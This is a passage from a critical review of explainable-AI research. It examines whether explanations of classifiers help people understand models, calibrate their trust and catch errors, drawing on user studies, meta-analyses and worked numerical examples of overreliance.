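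The study had only 30 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between real and empty explanations. It also measured trust rather than understanding. The cooking-video experiment suggests the effect has a limit, since explanations that belonged to a different question made people reject more of the system's right answers. Unlike an empty explanation, which gives users nothing to contradict, a mismatched one can look wrong.

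### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

A true and informative explanation can mislead people who read too much into it. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models used medical measurements, not images, to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. These models were simple enough that the researchers could guarantee every explanation was faithful.

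Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each one. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false, but for the other, the right answer was "cannot infer from the explanation".

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves open | People right about what it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of outcomes for two measurements | How changing these two affects the prediction | Whether they matter most | 85% |
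| Bar chart of importance | How much the model relies on each measurement | Whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk | 68% |
| Counterfactual sentence | A change that would alter the prediction | Whether the measurements it mentions matter most | 53% |
| The model's formula or tree | How the model calculates its output | The combined effect of several changes | 50% |

People were much worse at recognising what the explanations left out. They did best with the counterfactual sentences, where 39% chose "cannot infer"; random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. Skill at reading what the explanations did show made no significant difference to how well they did this.

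People who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart or the model itself were significantly more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't draw one. The difference was not significant for the other two explanations.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understood best were also the most misleading. Their data only partly support this. People overinterpreted the two charts more often than the counterfactual sentences, but not significantly more often than the formula or tree, which they found hardest to understand.

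The test may also exaggerate the problem. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Some may have been reluctant to choose an answer that looked like giving up. Others may have relied on what they knew about health. Somebody could agree with the statement that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes because it sounds medically plausible, without having misread the bar chart. That would still be a mistake about the model, but closer to belief projection.

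### Mistakes that look reasonable

Seeing similar examples can make a wrong label seem more correct. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) showed people handwritten digits with a classifier's labels, either alone or with similar digits from the training data. Ford and Keane recount in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (2022) that people who saw the examples rated wrong labels as more correct, although they still recognised them as errors. The examples did not change ratings of right labels.

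A user who rates a wrong label more mildly may still understand the error. If a sloppy 9 labelled "4" appears beside three 4s that look just like it, she can see why the classifier made the mistake and might rate the label more mildly because she finds the error forgivable. The milder rating becomes a problem when she can't tell that the label is wrong.

Ford and Keane tested that situation with digits from Kannada, a language of southern India. Their 96 participants were native English speakers from the United States, Britain and Ireland. Participants first saw a typical version of each symbol. They then all judged labels for both ordinary and Kannada digits, each shown with three similar training examples. Nine of the 21 labels in each set were wrong.

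| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels recognised as right | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Correctness rating for wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Helpfulness rating for explanations of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Time spent on each wrong label | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |

The percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings. If so, people who took a side on a wrong Kannada label accepted it more often than they rejected it. They spent no longer on these labels than on wrong labels for ordinary digits, and still rated the explanations as fairly helpful.

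People who read English know how much a 2 can vary before it becomes another digit. They don't know this about Kannada digits, and three similar symbols can't show them which variations would make a different digit. The examples did not make up for this missing knowledge, but since everyone saw examples, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

### What an explanation cannot supply

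Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that no explanation drawn only from a model can make up for that kind of knowledge. They separate three things a user might understand about an input x: the true answer f(x), the model's output g(x), and whether the model is wrong:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

Methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM calculate an explanation from the model, so the explanation can help a user predict the model's output even if she knows nothing about the subject. Chen and colleagues assume that this output is the best answer the model can give. Under that assumption, if she can already see the output, the explanation gives her no further evidence about the true answer. She can do better than accept the output only if she has what they call task-specific intuitions, which include both knowledge and hunches about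 the subject.

They illustrate this with an alien who can't read human languages and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with sport, but not whether the model is right to do so.

The argument is easier to test on a medical image. A hypothetical classifier that looks for tumours in prostate scans labels 100 scans "tumour", and 80 of the labels are right. The heatmap highlights a spot inside the prostate in 80 of the 100 scans, and 72 of those labels are right. It highlights a spot outside the prostate in the other 20, and only eight of those labels are right.

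A user who can't find the prostate on a scan has no reason to treat any of the bright spots on 100 heatmaps differently. If she accepts all 100 labels, she is right 80 times. A user who knows where the prostate is can accept the 80 labels based on a spot inside it and reject the 20 based on something outside it. She is right to accept 72 of the 80 and right to reject 12 of the 20, so she is right 84 times in all. She does better with the same heatmaps because she knows enough to judge them.

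Knowledge can also mislead the user. If 14 of those 20 labels had been right, rejecting them would have left her with eight fewer correct answers. Chen and colleagues give a real example from software that detects fake hotel reviews. The word "Chicago" helps to identify the fakes because the fake reviews in the data were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. But the word looks irrelevant, so a sensible user might reject a decision based on it. A user could learn something new from an explanation that highlights the word, but only if she works out why it matters.

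This argument covers single decisions, not what people learn about a model over time, and it fits confidence scores less well than heatmaps. Although a score comes from the model alone, if the scores are well calibrated, even a user who knows no anatomy can learn that a label scored 0.51 is more doubtful than one scored 0.99. She may still do best to accept both labels, but she has a better idea of where the errors are.

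It is also unclear what counts as task-specific knowledge. Nguyen's participants could reject a wrong bird label just by comparing markings. If that counts, nearly everyone has some task-specific knowledge, and the argument rules out less than it seems to.

### Agreeing without intuitions

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on intuitions, though they say it does not directly test their theorems. They asked 242 people to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a simulated AI's prediction, and which of the two features had supposedly mattered more to that prediction. For some participants, the researchers replaced the names of the features with "A" and "B".

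People who saw the anonymous features agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who saw the real names. The researchers take this as evidence that people rely on an AI when they can't judge it. But the size and direction of the gap depend on the cases the researchers chose, because half of the AI's predictions contradicted common sense, such as a low income for a highly educated person.

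Among 70 people who held the expected beliefs, that education matters more than age and that both go with higher income, agreement with the AI depended mainly on whether its prediction fitted those beliefs. When it did, they agreed 90.7% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% if it highlighted age. When it didn't, they agreed no more than 25% of the time. So if every prediction had made sense, people who knew the feature names would probably have agreed with the AI more often than people who didn't.

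The explanation itself had a modest effect. With the predictions held constant, highlighting the feature people expected raised agreement by about seven points. Agreement differed by around 60 points depending on whether the prediction matched their own expectations. People can also agree with a wrong prediction, and nothing in the experiment shows that the explanations helped them tell good predictions from bad ones.

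### Choosing examples for the user

If false understanding comes from what a user already believes, the best explanation may differ from one user to the next. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, designed a system that chooses examples on this basis. It first finds concepts in the classifier, such as colour or shape. The user then labels some pictures, and the system estimates how far she relies on each concept, from 0 to 1. This gives it a simulated user, which it uses to score each training picture:

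score = p(classifier's label | picture) − p(classifier's label | picture and explanation)

Here p is the simulated user's confidence in the classifier's label. If p falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when the system adds the explanation, the picture scores 0.4. A large fall may mean that the user had been reaching the right label for reasons the classifier doesn't share. The system shows the user the pictures with the highest scores.

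Rong and colleagues base this rule on the hypercorrection effect, a finding from educational psychology that people learn more from a correction when they were confident in their mistake. This is encouraging because it suggests that a user who is sure of a wrong idea can still learn well from a correction, as long as something exposes the mistake.

In a test with 100 people, half saw examples chosen by I-CEE and half saw examples chosen by Bayesian teaching. Participants studied 20 explanations for each of two tasks, traffic signs and seabirds, and then predicted the classifier's labels for 15 new pictures. On traffic signs, people with I-CEE's examples were 11.5% more accurate, a statistically significant difference, and also felt they understood more. On birds, the two groups did about equally well overall. For the six birds that the classifier mislabelled, I-CEE's group predicted 46.3%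 of the labels correctly and the other group 40.3%, a difference of about a third of a question per person.

The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped. The researchers encouraged everyone to think like one invented user, who could tell apart only two of the four classes, and chose the examples for that user rather than for each individual. Only the simulations compared examples chosen for the right user with examples chosen for somebody else. The experiment supports choosing examples that address a known gap in knowledge, but not the harder step of finding each person's gap.

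### Filling the gap or marking it

Solving some of the problems requires giving users different information. Chen and colleagues suggest adding the model's record to the explanation, for example that it is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word. In the prostate example, the display could say that only eight of 20 labels were right when the highlighted spot lay outside the prostate. Users could act on that without knowing any anatomy, but someone would first have to check the labels and sort the heatmaps.

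Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding a second explanation to cover what the first leaves out. For example, their bar chart could include a note that the bars don't show whether a higher value raises the risk. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither study tested them.

Asking users to predict the label before they see it can also expose a false belief, because it makes them turn a vague feeling of understanding into an answer that can be wrong. The hypercorrection effect suggests that people learn well after a confident wrong answer. Several experiments already described used this routine, with mixed results. Glasgow's participants who were not given neighbours and Anderson's students improved little or not at all. Some of Baer's participants predicted well after practising with feedback, but many others stayed near chance. Everyone in these experiments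 predicted first, so we can't tell how much the prediction itself helped.

The feedback also has to match what the user is trying to learn. The analyst can test whether she can predict her software just by writing down a guess and then revealing its label. She needs somebody to tell her what the clip really showed if she wants to know whether she can catch the software's mistakes.

Without such checks, easier access to explanations could make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access gets easier. This is conjecture, but a user who can get a fluent answer on request has little reason to try explaining the matter herself.

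## Do explanations lead to well-placed trust and better decisions?

The cooking-video experiment showed that people can make better decisions with a system even if they don't understand it any better. People can also understand a system fairly well and still accept its mistakes. In DARPA's diagram, explanations lead to both better performance and appropriate trust. Researchers have tested this mostly by having people make decisions with an AI's advice. On average, people decide better with advice and an explanation than with no AI, but only slightly better than with the advice alone.

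### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's confidence in a system. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, such as by asking how strongly users agree that the system is dependable. Of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, 60 used surveys or questionnaires, and the others used interviews or observation. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A questionnaire alone can't show whether trust is well placed, because somebody who trusts a bad system may give the same answers as somebody who trusts a good one.

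Reliance is behaviour, and researchers measure it by counting how often people accept the system's output. Reliance can change when trust does not. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes an experiment by Wang and Ding in which people predicted whether a product would sell more than 10,000 units. Explanations made people follow the AI more closely and predict more accurately, but they did not report trusting it more.

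In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) sort each decision by whether the system was right and whether the user accepted its answer. Reliance is appropriate when the user accepts a right answer or corrects a wrong one. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

Suppose a system chooses between two labels and gets 80 of 100 cases right. Because there are only two labels, a user who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

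| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 12 | 17 |
| All answers accepted (out of 100) | 88 | 96 |
| Final answers right (out of 100) | 76 + 8 = 84 | 79 + 3 = 82 |

With explanations, users accept more of the system's answers but get fewer cases right. Underreliance, the share of right answers they reject, falls from 5% to about 1%, which gains them three cases. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers they accept, rises from 60% to 85%, which loses them five. This result could look like a success if a study reported only acceptance or only trust.

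Whether such a change helps depends on how accurate the system is. Let a be the system's accuracy and, as with the cooking videos, let r and w be the shares of its right and wrong answers that users accept. If explanations change r by Δr and w by Δw, they change the users' own accuracy by

a·Δr − (1 − a)·Δw

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.0375 − 0.2 × 0.25 = −0.02. If the system were right 95% of the time and users changed their behaviour in the same way, their accuracy would rise from about 92.3% to 94.6%. They would be no better at telling good answers from bad ones, and they would reach 95% by accepting every answer. Accuracy can therefore improve just because people defer more to a system that is better than they are.

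Even the overreliance score can overstate reliance, because people can agree with a wrong answer without relying on the system. Someone who ignores the system and guesses between two labels will match its wrong answers half the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues used a task with four possible answers partly because guessing then produces an overreliance score of only 25%.

### What the pooled studies found

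Haag's meta-analysis averages the effects found in 33 studies from 27 reports. All the studies involved classification decisions that researchers could mark as right or wrong, and each participant had only one kind of support. Haag left out studies in which people predicted a model's output, so the results concern decisions and don't directly measure understanding.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier pooled nine articles in much the same way. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

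| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Nine articles (2022) | 27 reports (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| The same kind of advice without explanations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, Haag's figures imply that AI advice with explanations raises scores by about five points over no AI, and by less than one point over the advice alone. So most of the benefit comes from the advice.

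Eight of the nine articles in the 2022 analysis are also in Haag's, so the agreement between the two analyses is less reassuring than it looks. An earlier version of Haag's analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), covered 14 papers and also found an average benefit of 0.09 over advice alone, but it was not statistically significant. Adding more studies made the estimate more precise but no larger.

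The benefit may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, using criteria such as whether researchers assigned participants to groups at random and whether they later excluded any. The average benefit of explanations over advice alone was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

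Effects can also be large in either direction even when the average is small. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so a designer who adds explanations to a new system could see a substantial gain or loss. The type of explanation does not seem to account for the variation. Haag's average effects were 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these did not differ significantly. Haag suggests that the effect depends instead on how well the explanation fits the task, which is plausible, but the analysis did not measure fit.

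Most of these studies used text or tables for tasks such as spotting fake reviews or predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Going by Haag's summaries, only eight of the 27 reports used images, and none tested explanations of an agent's policy. The figures therefore apply roughly to DARPA's analyst and poorly to its drone operator.

Atf and Lewis studied trust instead of accuracy and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper. Explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). The studies also varied a good deal, as expected given that they define trust in different ways. Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations lead people to trust the systems, or the answers, that deserve it.

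### Explanations that persuade

Many early studies could not show whether explanations helped people recognise an AI's mistakes, because the AI was much better at the task than the people were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such experiments. In one on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Explanations could improve people's scores in such a task just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often, and the AI alone would still have done better.

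Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, LIME or a person picked out the words or phrases that supported the answer. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book.

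The researchers recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each group after screening. They paid a bonus for each correct answer and, for the reviews, another for scoring above 90%, which nobody could earn by just copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their scores further. The results for books and the LSAT were similar, with no significant gain from explanations over confidence.

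As in the worked example, explaining the AI's answers on beer reviews and LSAT questions tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These changes roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy changed little. The pattern may not hold for every task, because Turek's summary of DARPA's experiments suggests that explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong.

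This pattern did not hold for the book reviews, where explanations improved participants' accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were easy for people to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. They had plenty of opportunity to learn this because they were given the correct answer after every review, but an analyst who rarely finds out what a clip really showed would have much less.

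Confidence scores were also hard to improve on because they already pointed to most of the errors. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. The researchers had first corrected the scores to match the AI's actual accuracy more closely, a step that many real interfaces may skip.

People's opinions of the system improved more than their decisions did. On LSAT questions, 63% of participants found the AI's assistance useful when it came with explanations that adapted to its confidence, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

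### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often choose whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit, even if unconsciously. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip both and accept the answer. In their example, an AI estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph. If it explains its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient, the user has several estimates to check instead of one.

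To test this idea, they asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the path.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Highlighted paths made no clear difference to overreliance in the two smaller sizes of maze but reduced it in the largest. In the largest mazes, people also chose the right exit more often when they could see the path, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. The explanation saves more work in a large maze because solving the maze takes a long time and following a line through it is relatively quick.

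In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to follow, for example a highlighted path instead of a written list such as "left, up, right". They also accepted fewer when a correct answer earned them more money. These results are evidence against the view that overreliance is unavoidable.

A highlighted path through a maze can prove that the answer is right, which most explanations of a deep network can't do. People only need to check that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A heatmap on a wolf's muzzle doesn't prove the label is right, since the network can use the muzzle and still give the wrong label. The maze studies therefore support explanations that let people check the answer, such as a link to the moment in a video when someone cuts an orange. They don't show that learning how a network works makes people better at checking,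 because participants didn't have to learn anything about the AI.

An analyst may also have different incentives from a participant in a paid experiment. She has more reason to check than someone earning $4 for 20 minutes of mazes if missing an important clip has serious consequences, but she may check less if she has hundreds of clips to review before her shift ends.

### Making people think first

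Designers can also require people to think before they accept the AI's answer. Features called cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick, intuitive judgement so that the user reasons more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Similarly, an AI interface can make the user wait before it shows an explanation.

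*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared forcing functions with simpler displays that presented an explanation beside the AI's recommendation. The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance but, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, also made people accept fewer correct recommendations. If a forced pause made the users with explanations in the worked example reject seven more of the AI's wrong answers and seven more of its right ones, overreliance would fall, but they would still get 82 cases right.

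People also tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose an interface by customer satisfaction could easily drop the one that worked best. Forcing functions helped people with a high "need for cognition", a tendency to enjoy demanding thought, more than they helped others. The people most likely to accept an answer without thinking may gain the least.

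### Picking mushrooms

Explanations did improve decisions in a group of experiments where participants saw pictures of mushrooms with an AI's assessment and decided whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would take it home. This task is closer to the analyst's work than judging beer reviews is, because the user has to compare a classifier's label with a picture and a mistake could be serious, at least in the imagined situation.

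Haag summarises three of these experiments. Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues ran one online, in which explanations generally improved people's decisions and helped them match their trust to the AI's reliability. Neither knowledge of mushrooms nor some teaching beforehand significantly affected performance. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues ran another at a public art festival, where visitors saw the AI's confidence with or without a heatmap of the areas that mattered. Visitors with heatmaps made better decisions, but their trust in the AI and acceptance of it did not change, so a questionnaire on trust would not have shown the benefit.

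In 2024, Humer and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation on the same mushroom task. All of them helped, and similar pictures from the training data helped most. This agrees with Nguyen's results for ordinary photographs, where people could reject a label by comparing the picture with similar training pictures. Both results fit the idea that explanations work when they make checking easier, but the mushroom experiments don't test it directly because they didn't vary how hard checking was.

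Other image studies in Haag's analysis had more mixed results. Explanations substantially improved people's guesses about which city a street photograph came from. In an experiment on species of wild bees, similar examples made people more accurate overall but also made them tend to trust the AI blindly. As the formula shows, accuracy and blind trust can increase together if the AI is accurate enough.

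### Evidence without a recommendation

All the systems described so far give an answer and then support it, which encourages people to look for reasons to agree. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that systems instead give evidence for and against each hypothesis the user is considering, without recommending one, and let the user decide.

Suppose the analyst thinks a clip shows two trucks loading, but it could also show them unloading. Under Miller's proposal, the software would show her evidence instead of labelling the clip. It might show that the crates start on the ground, which favours loading, and that one truck arrives with its tailgate down, which counts slightly against it. She would have to weigh this evidence herself and could not save effort by accepting a label. She could also ask about a possibility the software would have ranked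 low.

Some experiments have tested part of this idea by showing people evidence on both sides while still giving them the AI's recommendation. In Bansal's study, one display highlighted words that supported the AI's answer in one colour and words that supported the opposite answer in another. When the AI was unsure, people who saw both sides agreed with it less often than people who saw only the case for its answer, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Bansal and colleagues note that doubting the AI is useful only if people can then find the right answer themselves.

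A 2024 experiment by Reingold and colleagues, on fake hotel reviews, had a similar result. According to Haag, explanations that included evidence against the AI's prediction led to significantly less overreliance than explanations that gave only the evidence for it, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants in both experiments could still see what the AI recommended, so neither shows what would happen if it gave no recommendation.

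Leaving out the recommendation also has a drawback when the AI is much more accurate than its users. On the fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues cite, for example, evidence for and against an answer would have to help people a great deal for them to do as well as they could by copying the AI's answers. Miller's proposal is more promising when users have information that the system lacks. For example, an analyst may know which trucks usually visit a site.
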